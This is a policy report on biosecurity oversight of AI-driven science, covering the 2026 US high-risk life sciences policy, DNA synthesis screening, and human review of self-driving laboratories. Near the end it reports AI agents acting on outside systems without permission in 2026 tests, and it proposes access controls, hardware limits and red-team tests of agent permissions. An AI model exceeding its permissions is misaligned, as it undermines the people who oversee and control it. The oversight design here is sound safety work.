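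The award agreement should state in advance what will happen if a model fails its safety evaluation. Otherwise, a team that has promised to publish its model in month nine will have a strong incentive to dispute a bad result in month eight. A model that passes may still be unsafe, because evaluators may miss a dangerous use. For a borderline model, the manager could begin with monitored access and decide on wider release six months later. Waiting delays some useful research, but publishing the weights is almost impossible to reverse.

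Funding better detection, vaccines and treatments can reduce the damage when these precautions fail. A manager with a $100 million biology budget could reserve 5% for this work, and that $5 million would fund six to ten projects at the Genesis Mission's Phase I rates. This spending would not make a dangerous project acceptable, because a vaccine that arrives two years later cannot prevent the first infections.

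Countermeasures need realistic testing too. BioWatch, a US programme that looks for biological attacks in cities, has had problems with false alarms caused by natural microbes, according to the Federation of American Scientists. A team building a new detector should therefore test it on ordinary city air for months before asking public health officials to rely on it.

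## Research that existing rules do not cover

US rules on dangerous biological research apply mainly when someone plans to make or alter an organism with federal money. They may not cover a Genesis Mission team that only designs an organism on a computer, or a private laboratory that later builds it. Critics therefore worry that a dangerous design could pass from a federal programme to a private laboratory with no reviewer having the authority to stop it.

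### The July 2026 policy

The main rules are in the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July. According to Cobb's *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (2026), the White House released it eight days later. The policy carries out a May 2025 executive order and replaces the 2024 policy on dual-use research and potential pandemic pathogens, along with the oversight set up by federal documents from 2012, 2014 and 2017.

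The earlier approach relied on lists. The new one depends on what an experiment could produce, so a team cannot avoid review just because its virus is missing from a list. Research with a biological agent counts as dangerous gain-of-function research if it could seriously harm society and if it seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving at least one of seven outcomes:

1. making the agent more harmful, which includes creating "mirror" organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules
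2. weakening immunity to the agent or the effect of a vaccine against it
3. making the agent resist treatment or prevention, or making it harder to detect
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread
5. changing which hosts or tissues it infects
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
7. creating or reviving an eradicated or extinct agent

A student who grows bacteria that resist a common antibiotic produces the third outcome. But if the strain is harmless and other drugs kill it, the experiment is unlikely to meet the definition, because it could not seriously harm society.

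Federal money cannot pay for dangerous gain-of-function research. It can pay for "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, which could lead to one of the seven outcomes, but only after an independent body confirms that the project does not meet the stricter definition of "dangerous".

The lead investigator is the first to judge whether the work fits either definition, and must state the answer in writing before applying for federal money. An institution whose research could raise these questions needs a review committee of at least five qualified people without conflicts of interest, and an official who certifies its applications. If a project may fit a definition, the investigator and the committee write a first analysis of its risks and benefits. They must add a full assessment and a plan to keep the work from becoming dangerous if an agency is considering the project for funding.

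The agency sends these documents to a single government-wide review body. This body should make a recommendation within 90 days where practicable, or within 30 days for public health emergencies and critical national-security work. The agency then decides. If funded research later appears to meet the definition, the investigator must stop immediately and notify the institution and the agency within 24 hours.

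Violations can lead to the loss of current funding and a ban of up to five years on federal life sciences funding. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. Agencies must also make compliance a material condition of payment under the False Claims Act, so a false statement could lead to a case for defrauding the government. The review body may randomly audit up to a quarter of investigators' "no" answers each year.

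These duties extend to DOE. The U.S. Government policy counts scientists at government-owned, contractor-run laboratories as investigators, and most of DOE's national laboratories are of this type. The policy also counts funding for research capacity as life sciences research. DOE would therefore probably have to consider the policy when it funds a self-driving biology laboratory, even before anyone has planned an experiment there.

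### The clause on computation

The policy has one short passage on in silico research. The policy applies to proposals that include plans to create or modify an agent that would fit either definition, even if the agent was designed on a computer. Purely computational research "is not prohibited by this policy unless it involves an entity of concern", which means a foreign country, institution or individual that federal officials are supposed to list. The passage expressly permits researchers to use software "to design novel forms of biological agents".

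The phrase "not prohibited" leaves some doubt about whether computational work needs review, because potential dangerous gain-of-function research is also permitted but requires review. Under the policy, institutions with federal life sciences money are to check all their life sciences research, including bioinformatics, against the definitions. The policy also includes information hazards among the harms to society that investigators should consider.

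But both definitions require research with a biological agent, which the policy defines as a microorganism, infectious material or a component of either. A genetic sequence in a computer file is none of these. Under the more likely reading, a computational team has to state, at most, that the definitions do not apply, and its project never reaches the review body.

Under the White House's policy on high-risk life sciences, the Office of Science and Technology Policy will convene a group of agencies to follow developments where AI and biology meet. The group can only monitor and has no power to review or pause a project, although Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) described it as an oversight body.

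### Four cases

A team might want to use AI to find changes that would let an animal virus escape a vaccine, so that vaccine makers can prepare for them. How the policy affects this work depends on who pays for each step and where it happens.

| Case | Does the policy restrict the work? | Required outside review |
|---|---|---|
| Federal money pays for the design only | No, unless an entity of concern takes part | None |
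| Federal money pays for designing and making the virus | Yes | The government-wide body, if the work is potentially dangerous |
| The team designs on a federal platform and a private laboratory makes the virus | Uncertain | Possibly none |
| Private money pays for everything, at a company with no federal life sciences funding | No | None under this policy |

In the design-only case, the team could publish 1,000 candidate sequences without asking anyone outside its institution. A later request for federal money to build one would need review, but the sequences would already be public.

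When federal money pays for both steps, the policy works much as its drafters intended. DOE could not fund the team to make a virus that escapes the vaccine if an outbreak could cause serious harm. The team might instead propose to test isolated, non-infectious pieces of the virus, and the review body could judge whether this removed the danger. In a self-driving laboratory, though, software might choose a riskier variant overnight. The investigator can stop the work and report it only if the software pauses for approval or sends an alert.

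The case that combines a federal platform with a private laboratory matters most to the Genesis Mission. If the team tells DOE in its application that a company will build the virus, the application arguably includes plans to create an agent, and the policy applies. If the team finds the company six months later, DOE will have seen a proposal for computation only. The policy may also not cover users who receive free supercomputer time but no grant, because its duties fall on people and institutions that receive or apply for federal funds, and it defines an award as the provision of funds.

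If the company has a federal life sciences grant for unrelated work, it must identify dangerous or potentially dangerous research that it funds itself and report it once a year, but the policy does not forbid the company to continue that research. A company without federal funding is only "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar procedures. If it refuses, it may find it harder to win federal grants and contracts later, but this is little deterrent to a company that does not want them.

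The U.S. Government policy states in a footnote that stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research in the country, including wholly private work, would take further legislation. A group of agencies is to explore the options. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) notes that the United States has no single law on biosafety and biosecurity. The rules with enforceable legal penalties are those of the Federal Select Agent Program, which covers only certain agents and toxins. A private laboratory may therefore not have to follow these rules if it builds something new rather than handling a listed virus.

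### Late guidance and vague definitions

Agencies are supposed to issue their own guidance explaining the policy to researchers, but the policy sets two different deadlines. One part gives them 120 days from its issue, until 17 November 2026, and another gives them 180 days, until 16 January 2027. The National Institutes of Health notice *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) used the shorter deadline. No agency appears to have issued the guidance by early December.

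NIH has kept the projects it flagged under the 2025 order on pause until both the guidance and the review body exist, so the delay does not let dangerous federally funded experiments go ahead. Some of the paused projects may be safe, but their teams cannot find out yet. Meanwhile, nobody has told computational teams what "not prohibited" means in practice.

Scientists gave the policy a mixed reception, and even some supporters of tighter regulation feared that its vague wording would make the rules harder to follow, according to a press summary, SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). Their concern has some basis. Under the policy, an experiment "has the potential" for an outcome if experts would expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood", but no number is given. One specialist might draw the line at 1% and another at 10%. Harm to society can include trade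 losses, so a plant scientist studying a crop disease may have to guess how export markets would react.

Even the seven outcomes have caused some confusion. The outcome on susceptibility covered only people in the 2025 order, which NIH's *Implementation Update* reproduced. The July policy added animals and plants, but Cobb's summary of it still mentioned only people. A livestock researcher who relied on the summary could answer the question wrongly.

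The main defence of broad wording is that a precise list soon goes out of date. AI strengthens this defence because it can suggest organisms that no list anticipated. The policy's own categories are also probably narrow in practice. *Most gain of function research is not dangerous* (2026) describes a review by Gene Godbold and colleagues of roughly 20,000 papers with "gain of function" in their titles or abstracts. Only 15 described experiments that met the federal criteria for dangerous gain of function research. The review appeared before the July policy, and it counted only papers that use the phrase, so it does not measure how much dangerous research goes by other names.

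### Whether to review computation

One argument for reviewing computational work is that a federal agency may fund a dangerous design and, once it is published, cannot control who builds it. A review required only when someone seeks federal money to make the organism would miss anyone who doesn't need that money. According to Homeland Security Newswire, Alexander Norman and Dalan Bailey proposed in Nature that policies on dual-use research should reflect the emerging risks of AI.

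Checks on the physical step may also fail. The Congressional Research Service cites a warning from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that AI could design dangerous DNA sequences that current screening tools would miss. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026), the biologist Steph Guerra presents a strategy with several layers of protection. Reviewing the riskiest designs could be one of them.

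Opponents of wider review can point out that a digital design cannot infect anyone, and many designs would not work if built. The Congressional Research Service notes that researchers have to make and test an AI-generated sequence to learn whether it does what the model predicted. A team can produce a million sequences in an afternoon, so requiring review of each one would make the few that matter hard to find. Researchers facing long delays could also move to a private computer, where the government would see less of their work.

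ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* argues for controls on DNA and RNA synthesis. Designs have to be made into physical DNA or RNA before they can do harm, and relatively few companies make these molecules. A rule for these suppliers puts little burden on AI developers.

The two sides disagree mostly about how reliably the physical step can be controlled. If every DNA supplier checked every order with a tool that recognised new threats, reviewing designs would add little. No country has such a system, and the US rules on suppliers have the same gap for privately funded work as the July policy. This supports reviewing computational work, but only designs and models that would lead to dangerous gain-of-function research if someone built what they describe. Most protein design, drug discovery and crop modelling would not need review.

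### Screening DNA orders

Suppliers of custom DNA screen orders by comparing the requested sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins and checking who the customer is. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the practice to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus from chemicals. A few years later, private groups wrote screening software for voluntary use.

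In 2024 the US government made nucleic acid synthesis screening a condition of federal life sciences funding. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* describes the rule, which required funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that followed the framework. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace the framework.

Meanwhile, the older framework was due to become stricter. From 13 October 2026, suppliers would have to detect sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, even if they do not resemble anything on a government list. AI-designed sequences need this kind of check. But less than two weeks before the deadline, Ram (2026) reported in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the government had not issued the promised guidance on how to do this.

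The White House published the replacement on 5 November 2026, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes it in detail. Anyone who receives federal life sciences funding, directly or through another recipient, must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of a genetic sequence) with a NIST-verified tool. They must also check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.

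The new policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in the customer's own laboratory. These matter for self-driving laboratories, where an AI agent could send a sequence to an on-site machine without placing an order. The machine may run only jobs that a verified screening tool has authorised, apart from limited offline use under conditions that NIST has verified.

According to Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a digest of regulatory changes, NIH's notice says the requirements take effect on 13 July 2027 for DNA and RNA and on 11 October 2027 for benchtop machines. Until then, NIH's existing requirements under the 2024 framework continue. NIST's part of the work depends on available funding.

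A privately funded laboratory can still buy DNA from a supplier that does not screen its customers. Many major suppliers screen all their customers voluntarily, but a supplier that sells only to private buyers has a financial reason not to. Customers can also order from abroad, and ChinaTalk estimates that about 34% of the world's DNA suppliers are in China. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that US requirements for access to the American market could lead foreign suppliers to screen as well. A foreign company would have to meet those requirements to sell to American universities, but it could screen other customers less carefully unless the rules prevented it.

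Congress could close the gap for private buyers by making screening mandatory. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, along with leaders of companies that make DNA, asked for this in an open letter in June 2026, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). It is fairly unusual for an industry to ask for binding rules on its own sales, but suppliers that already screen have a commercial reason to do so, because they compete with firms that do not pay for screening.

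Both chambers of Congress have bipartisan biosecurity bills. The Senate bill, S. 3741, would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require gene synthesis companies to screen DNA orders. Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* reports that it would also require an assessment of gaps in federal biosecurity authority and a plan to close them. The assessment could matter more for AI-for-science programmes than the screening requirement, because it could cover design work and private laboratories as well as DNA orders. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants sponsors to combine the Senate bill with its House counterpart, H.R. 10197, and pass the result early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027.

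NIH (2026) has drafted a biosafety policy that would not cover computational research either. The policy would cover a wider range of hazards than NIH's current guidelines, including natural pathogens and toxins, but it would apply only to biomedical research in laboratory settings at institutions with NIH support. The comment period for NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) closed on 19 October.

### How Europe and the UK differ

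The European Union's AI Act leaves out much of the same design work for a different reason. The Act regulates AI systems and models as products, and it exempts those developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. A university that builds a virus-design model purely for research therefore has no duties under the Act for that model. If a company later sells the model for commercial use, the exemption no longer applies.

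The Act usually covers general-purpose models because their developers do not make them solely for research. Developers of the most powerful ones must assess and reduce serious risks, which can include help with biological weapons. A chatbot that answers biology questions may therefore face stricter rules than a specialised model that designs viral proteins, even if the specialised model is more useful to an expert who wants to cause harm.

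Europe has firmer rules on the physical step. A 2009 EU directive on genetically modified microorganisms, including viruses, requires users to assess the risks and contain the work, whoever funds it. Great Britain kept similar rules in its 2014 regulations. Laboratories there must notify the authorities before they begin and get consent for the two most hazardous classes of work. In the fourth case above, a British company could design the virus freely but would legally need consent to build a high-risk version.

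The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act, so it has no research exemption to interpret. Its 2023 Biological Security Strategy sets priorities for the government but does not create legal duties for laboratories. The government's 2024 guidance on DNA screening was voluntary. A British programme manager who wants designs reviewed would therefore have to require it in the terms of a grant, as an American one would.

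### What a manager can require

Award conditions can cover design work because they do not depend on the policy's definition of a biological agent. The simplest test is whether the result would fit either definition if someone built the design. If it would, the manager can require the institution's review committee to examine the work before the team trains the model or publishes the designs. The committee will need advice from someone who understands AI models, since the policy requires only that its members know life sciences.

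For work that moves from a federal platform to a private laboratory, the agreement could include this condition: "The recipient will not make an organism designed in this project, or give the design to anyone else to make, until the named DOE official has approved the plan in writing." The official could approve low-risk organisms as a group, so that a team working on enzymes for recycling plastic would not have to seek approval every week.

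The same terms should apply to people who receive only computing time. DOE can put the terms in the platform's user agreement, which avoids the question of whether computing time counts as funding. A private partner that wants the design should also sign the terms and agree to the review that a federally funded laboratory would need. Some companies will refuse if this means opening all their research to the government. The manager can limit the condition to organisms that come from the federal project, which DOE has the best reason to control.

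The manager could require DNA screening before 2027. Until NIST verifies tools and the government certifies suppliers, teams could buy from companies that follow the protocol of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group whose members screen both sequences and customers. The requirement should cover orders that private partners place for the project with their own money.

Clear criteria would make these decisions more consistent. RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) recommends that agencies adopt an open decision framework that defines criteria for dangerous gain-of-function research and that both experts and AI reviewers could use. Because this is a working paper, agencies should test the approach before relying on it. A manager could begin by replacing "non-trivial likelihood" with a stated threshold, such as a 5% chance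 as judged by two outside specialists.

To test the criteria, the manager could give two reviewers the same 20 past projects and compare their answers. If they disagree on six, the wording probably needs more work. The manager could also give the projects to an AI reviewer and check whether it misses any that both people flagged. The AI reviewer should not clear a project alone until it has done well on a much larger set, including descriptions written to make risky work sound routine.

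Conditions need penalties that the manager can impose. DOE can suspend a user's account within minutes, while a fraud case may take years. It can also withhold a payment until the team has reported where its designs went. Neither measure works once the project has ended and DOE has paid in full, so the duty to ask before building should continue for a fixed period after that, perhaps five years, and DOE should refuse future awards and platform access to anyone who breaches it. Agency lawyers should check these terms before the call for proposals opens, because changing an existing agreement usually requires the other side's consent.

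## When experiments outrun their reviewers

Award conditions can give a reviewer authority over every experiment in a project, but not the time to examine them all. When experiments arrive faster than they can be reviewed, either the backlog grows or someone signs the approvals without really checking the experiments.

Suppose a self-driving laboratory sends a reviewer 60 plans a week and she can examine 50. After 20 weeks, 200 plans are waiting, and a new plan will wait four weeks for review. If her manager tells her to clear the queue without extra help, she has to spend less time on each plan. She can fall behind even if she receives fewer than 50 plans a week on average, because automated workflows often produce plans in large batches.

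Critics of high-speed workflows expect this to become common, for these reasons:

1. Automation increases the number of experiments faster than institutions add reviewers.
2. A reviewer who spends too little time on an experiment will miss dangers that a proper review would catch.
3. Officials who have promised faster research will not let experiments wait for long.
4. Therefore, reviewers will approve more experiments without checking them properly, and some harmful ones will go ahead.

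The argument assumes that a person has to review each experiment separately. A reviewer who approves experiments in groups may keep up easily, but only if someone has made sure that nothing in each group is dangerous.

### 36,000 experiments in six months

In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported on a project that ran fast enough to test this argument. At Ginkgo's cloud laboratory in Boston, robots carry out experiments sent as software instructions. OpenAI connected its GPT-5 model to the laboratory to find a cheaper way of making protein without living cells. The method mixes DNA, an extract from broken-up bacteria and various chemicals. The test protein glows green, so a machine can measure how much each mixture makes.

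In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe six rounds of experiments. GPT-5 designed recipes for plastic plates with 384 tiny wells. A typical plate held four copies each of 78 recipes, plus control samples. Software checked each design, robots mixed and incubated the samples, and the measurements went back to GPT-5 for the next round.

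| Round | Plates | Recipes | What people changed | Review time at two minutes per recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 146 | 7,502 | Adjusted ingredients so that robots could dispense them more precisely | 250 hours |
| 2 | 32 | 1,656 | Gave GPT-5 the first results | 55 hours |
| 3 | 64 | 3,586 | Added ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested | 120 hours |
| 4 | 48 | 3,211 | Improved the DNA and bacterial extract, and gave GPT-5 internet access, data tools and an earlier team's paper | 107 hours |
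| 5 | 62 | 4,244 | Continued much as before | 141 hours |
| 6 | 128 | 7,809 | Graded GPT-5's reasoning against criteria written by experts | 260 hours |

The rounds add up to 28,008 recipes, slightly fewer than the 29,527 that Smith and colleagues report for the same 480 plates. They report 36,000 recipes on more than 580 plates for the whole project. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) uses these larger figures. If each recipe counts as one experiment, the project ran about 36,000 experiments in six months.

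The cheapest recipe made the protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the $698 the earlier team reported, and produced 27% more protein per litre. The result applies to one protein. When the researchers tried one of their recipes on 12 others, only six appeared in clearly visible amounts on a standard test. All the researchers were current or former employees of the two companies, which also paid for the work.

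People did more of this work than the word "autonomous" suggests. Ginkgo's staff wrote the instructions for the robots, eight people prepared or loaded materials, and six monitored the laboratory remotely. Staff also manually ran the test-tube experiments that produced the $422 figure. Buntz (2026) cautioned in *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* that AI was not solely responsible for the gains. OpenAI acknowledged that improving the protocols and handling the ingredients had required human oversight.

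The staff had some minor trouble keeping up with GPT-5. Its notebook entries about its designs contained so many ideas for new ingredients that the staff asked it to rank them. Letting the model rank them was a sensible way to choose ingredients, but it would be a poor way to handle safety warnings.

### How much review the project would have needed

At two minutes per experiment, reviewing all 36,000 would take 1,200 hours, or 30 working weeks of 40 hours. The project lasted about 26 weeks, so a single full-time reviewer would still have had about 4,800 experiments left to review when it ended.

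Two reviewers could have kept up on average, so paying for more of them can close a gap of this size. But the delays would still have been considerable. If the two had needed to approve every recipe in the sixth round before it began, the robots would have waited more than three weeks. By comparison, the last three rounds took two months in total.

In two minutes, a reviewer could compare the ingredients with a list, which software does faster, but could not think carefully about how a dozen of them might react together. At 20 minutes per review, the same project would have needed about 12 full-time reviewers.

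The problem grows across a national programme. If 30 of the Genesis Mission's 297 first-year projects worked at Ginkgo's pace, spending just two minutes checking each experiment would take 36,000 hours every six months, enough to occupy about 35 people full-time.

Checking a random sample takes much less time. If one experiment in 1,000 broke a rule, there would be 36 breaches among the 36,000. A sample of 300 would have about a 26% chance (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰) of including at least one. For a 95% chance, the sample would need about 3,000 experiments, which would take 100 hours to review.

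Even a sample of 3,000 would contain only about three of the 36 breaches. The manager would learn that there was a problem, and the team would then have to search for the rest. If one of the 36,000 experiments were dangerous, the sample would include it about 8% of the time. Random checks are therefore useful for finding common mistakes but offer little protection against a rare disaster.

Sampling works better when the reviewer knows how mistakes tend to cluster. In the Ginkgo project, two of the 480 plates had serious design errors that the team discovered only after running them. In one, a unit conversion error left every well with only two sugars. Checking one recipe from each plate would have taken a reviewer 16 hours and would certainly have caught that error.

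Approval between rounds needs the fewest decisions. Six rounds require six approvals, including one before the first. If each approval takes a full working day, the total is 48 hours instead of 1,200. The reviewer can look at the previous results, ask what has changed and decide whether to allow the next round.

Once a round starts, however, thousands of experiments may run before the reviewer sees another result. Approving the round makes sense only if the team has set limits in advance on what GPT-5 can order and what the equipment can do. Smith and colleagues made changes between rounds, but they describe these as ways to improve the experiment, not as safety reviews.

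### Before, during and after a run

A reviewer can approve an experiment before it runs, supervise it while it runs or audit it afterwards. The choice affects which harms the reviewer can prevent.

| Type of review | What it can prevent | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before a run | Use of a forbidden material, a known unsafe mixture or an oversized batch | A fault that develops in the equipment |
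| Supervision during a run | Damage from a slow leak or gradual overheating | A sudden explosion, or a danger that no sensor measures |
| Audit after a run | A repeat of the mistake, or the release of a dangerous result | Harm that has already happened |

Some experiments happen too fast for a person to supervise. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a safety framework for self-driving laboratories from researchers at several Chinese institutions, cites a technique that heats materials to more than 3,000 kelvin (about 2,700°C) within milliseconds. A technician watching a screen could not react in time, so the equipment has to limit the energy or shut off the power.

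Audits are more useful for in silico research, because a reviewer who examines the results before publication can still prevent most of the harm. The audit has to happen before an agent can post the results online or send a design to a robotic laboratory.

An auditor also needs the original data. According to *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science*, a DOE-sponsored roadmap, some instruments now produce data so quickly that software filters it on arrival. Nobody can later examine a signal that the software has discarded. The roadmap therefore recommends recording what the software removed and why. For hazardous work, a manager could also require the laboratory to keep a small random sample of the unfiltered data.

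### Did people ever review every experiment?

Defenders of automation can object that science has never required separate approval for each experiment. Once a biosafety committee approves a project, a student may run hundreds of tests without asking it again. Most of Ginkgo's 36,000 recipes combined familiar ingredients in different amounts, and requiring a person to approve each one would hold automated labs to a stricter standard than students.

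Critics can reply that the student chose each test, even though nobody formally reviewed them. A person choosing the next experiment may notice that a quantity looks wrong or remember that a similar mixture overheated last month. This informal check disappears when software chooses the experiments, even if the official approval process stays the same.

Software began choosing experiments long before GPT-5, although the loss identified in the reply is real. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* describes two robotic systems that selected and ran their own experiments. Adam studied yeast genes in work published from 2004, and Eve was used for early drug discovery in work published in 2015. Both worked on narrow problems, so people could anticipate most of what the robots might do.

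GPT-5 had more freedom than Adam or Eve. It could search the internet from the fourth round onwards, and it suggested more than 20 new ingredients. Ginkgo's staff no longer chose individual recipes, but they still controlled what could go into them by deciding which of the new ingredients to buy.

For routine work, it may be enough for people to carefully review the whole range of experiments the software can choose from, without choosing each one themselves. They should review the range again when it changes, such as when a team adds a new chemical, moves from 20 microlitres to 20 litres or gives the agent access to another machine.

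### Permitted materials and ranges

The first control is a list of what the workflow may use and do, which *Safe-SDL* calls an operational design domain. Software rejects any plan that includes an unlisted material, goes outside the permitted temperature range or puts steps in a forbidden order. A list of permitted materials is safer than a list of forbidden ones because it also excludes dangerous materials that nobody thought to forbid.

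Ginkgo's software worked similarly, checking the layout of each plate, the control samples, and the available ingredients and their volumes. The team asked GPT-5 for twice as many designs as they needed because some would fail these checks.

The two faulty plates show that the software could enforce only the rules its developers had written. One was the plate of sugars. In the other, GPT-5 changed the amount of a required solution to make room for other ingredients, and the total volume exceeded the 20-microlitre specification. The team then added a rule to prevent that error. Two failures in 480 plates is a good record, and neither appears to have done any harm.

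A second AI model might catch some of the other mistakes, but the project offers little support for relying on one. In the first three rounds, another language model acted as lead scientist and scored GPT-5's designs. Some of the best recipes came from designs with low scores, and Smith and colleagues could not show that higher scores meant better designs. The experiments tested for cheap protein, so a model trained to look for hazards could do better, but its developers would need to prove that separately.

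The limits also have to cover combinations, because two chemicals that are safe separately may produce a toxic gas together. Thirty permitted ingredients make 435 possible pairs, and a chemist would need about 73 hours to review them at ten minutes each. The chemist does this only once, before the first run. But the same ingredients also make 4,060 possible groups of three, so a new workflow should start with fewer ingredients or with ones that chemists already understand well.

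Small quantities provide further protection. Ginkgo's project produced almost 150,000 measurements, but at 20 microlitres per well the mixtures would fill only about three litres. Limiting volume works well for most chemicals but much less well for viruses and bacteria, which can multiply after they escape.

### Testing a plan before the robots act

*Safe-SDL* proposes a fixed sequence for every physical action:

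1. The AI planner submits a request, and the software records it.
2. The software reserves the equipment and reads the sensors.
3. A simulation predicts what will happen at each stage.
4. A separate program compares the prediction with the safety limits.
5. If the plan passes, the equipment carries it out while sensors watch for differences from the prediction.
6. The software confirms that the result matches the plan.

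If any check fails, the software stops the action and records the reason. In one example from the framework, an AI planner proposes adding all of the catalyst (the substance that speeds up the reaction) at once. The simulation predicts that the temperature will rise to 300°C, beyond what the reactor can handle. The software rejects the plan, and the planner produces a new one that adds the catalyst drop by drop over 30 minutes.

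The sequence is modelled on databases, which can cancel a failed transaction and restore the previous record. A laboratory often cannot undo a step such as mixing two liquids. The simulation therefore has to catch the most serious errors before the robots act, but it will be least reliable for new reactions, where chemists have little data. A manager could require larger safety margins for these reactions or have a person approve them.

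*Safe-SDL* points to existing systems that use parts of this approach but leaves results from deployments to later versions. It therefore offers a reasonable design but does not yet show how often the full system would stop a dangerous experiment or reject a safe one.

### Where to put hold points

Hold points are most useful when an experiment leaves familiar territory. The award agreement could require one in these situations:

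- at the end of each round
- before the first use of a new material, organism or machine
- when a batch is more than ten times larger than any before it
- when a measurement differs from the prediction by more than an agreed amount
- when the supplier changes the AI model.

The manager has to limit how often the workflow stops. If 1% of 36,000 experiments trigger a hold and each takes ten minutes to review, the reviews take 60 hours. At 10%, they take 600 hours, and reviewers may fall behind again. *Safe-SDL* warns that people lose concentration when a system gives them too much to watch, and that oversight can become a rubber stamp. If the workflow stops too often, the team should narrow the permitted range so that fewer experiments need a decision.

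A reviewer also has to be available when the workflow stops for approval. If it stops at 6 p.m. on Friday and the reviewer returns at 9 a.m. on Monday, it will stand idle for 63 hours. The laboratory can pay for an on-call reviewer or give the robots approved low-risk work in the meantime, but the workflow should never treat a missing reply as approval.

The person who approves the work needs to understand the plan. Osprey, an existing system that *Safe-SDL* describes, requires human approval before an agent can use hardware. It shows the reviewer the order of the steps, the resources each step needs and the safety assessment. For a long plan, a one-page summary of what has changed since the last approval would help more than another copy of the whole plan.

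Some evidence suggests that organisations already use similar controls. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* cites a study of AI agents in everyday use, which found that most completed only a handful of steps before a person intervened. The teams in the study named reliability as their main obstacle. The study shows that frequent human checks are workable, but it was not specific to laboratories and does not show that such checks prevent laboratory accidents.

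Screening designs before robots make them is less established. The roadmap describes this screening as largely voluntary and makes it a goal for the coming year. It also scores the field on 14 older goals, such as shared equipment interfaces and better records of AI decisions. As of July 2026, it lists none of these as fully achieved, six as partly achieved, seven as open and one as redefined.

### Limits built into the equipment

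Some limits should work even if the AI model, the planning software and the network all fail. *Safe-SDL* would put these limits on separate hardware close to the machine, running a small program that engineers can check thoroughly. The AI planner could request an action but could not change the limits.

The framework uses a control barrier function to calculate how fast a machine may approach a limit. If a reactor must stay below 80°C, its safety margin, h, is 80 minus the current temperature. The controller might let the margin shrink by no more than a tenth of its current value per minute, a rule engineers write as dh/dt ≥ −0.1h.

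At 30°C the margin is 50 degrees, so the temperature may rise by up to 5 degrees a minute. At 70°C it may rise by only 1 degree a minute, and at 80°C it may not rise at all. If the AI planner asks for 3 degrees a minute at 70°C, the controller reduces the heating to allow only 1. It does not change safe commands.

This guarantee depends on accurate sensors and enough cooling. If the reaction produces heat faster than the cooling system can remove it, turning off the heater will not keep the reactor below 80°C. High-pressure equipment therefore also needs a mechanical relief valve, which opens without any software. Engineers have long used such valves, so this part of the proposal rests on much more experience than the AI-specific parts.

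In biology, an equivalent limit could be a locked freezer that the robot cannot open. A software rule against using a dangerous sample is useful, but locking the sample away also protects against a mistake in the rule.

### What the logs should contain

Investigators need a provenance log, which records where a result came from and how the laboratory produced it. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* recommends keeping the plan, the agent's commands, the versions of the model and data, the human approvals and the outcome of any checks. *Safe-SDL* proposes digitally signing each record and storing it where nobody can change it.

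The log should include rejected plans and failed runs. If an agent requests a forbidden chemical 40 times and the software blocks each request, no accident has happened, but the manager should find out why the requests continue. A record of only successful experiments would omit them.

Logs also record small departures from the approved plan. Ginkgo normally incubated its samples for 20 hours, but sometimes for up to 30 when the laboratory was busy. This probably mattered little for safety because the mixture contained no living cells. Ten extra hours could matter much more for a growing microbe, and a reviewer who saw only the original plan would not know about them.

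A manager can use the same log to check the reviewers. If someone approved 500 experiments in an hour, each received about seven seconds of attention. The reviewer may have had a good reason, such as nearly identical experiments. If not, the manager should reduce the workload or add reviewers before that person approves anything else.

To prevent accidents, a laboratory that keeps a log also needs someone to read it and automatic alerts for events that cannot wait until the next audit.

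### Who can stop the work

Anyone in the laboratory should be able to stop a run, including a technician who thinks something is wrong but cannot explain why. Only a named person should be able to restart it. The manager's promise not to cut funding over an honestly reported near miss should also cover false alarms, or people may hesitate to stop a run.

Stopping an experiment has to leave the equipment in a safe state. Cutting all the power could turn off the cooling or ventilation, so each machine needs its own shutdown procedure. The laboratory should test these procedures with harmless materials. If a remote supervisor needs 12 minutes to stop a run and a leak becomes dangerous in five, the equipment needs an automatic shut-off.

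The agent should not be able to restart the run, change the limits or give itself access to another system. During tests in 2026, AI agents acted on outside computer systems without permission. A laboratory should therefore enforce its limits through access controls and hardware rather than rely on written instructions to the model. The community roadmap describes one useful method, already in commercial use, in which an agent's permission covers a single action and then expires.

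A manager could test the agent's access controls by asking an independent team to give the agent a task it can finish only by exceeding its permissions. The test should use an isolated copy of the system with no real equipment attached. If the agent gets past the controls, the laboratory should fix them before the next physical run.

### Incident reports and greater freedom

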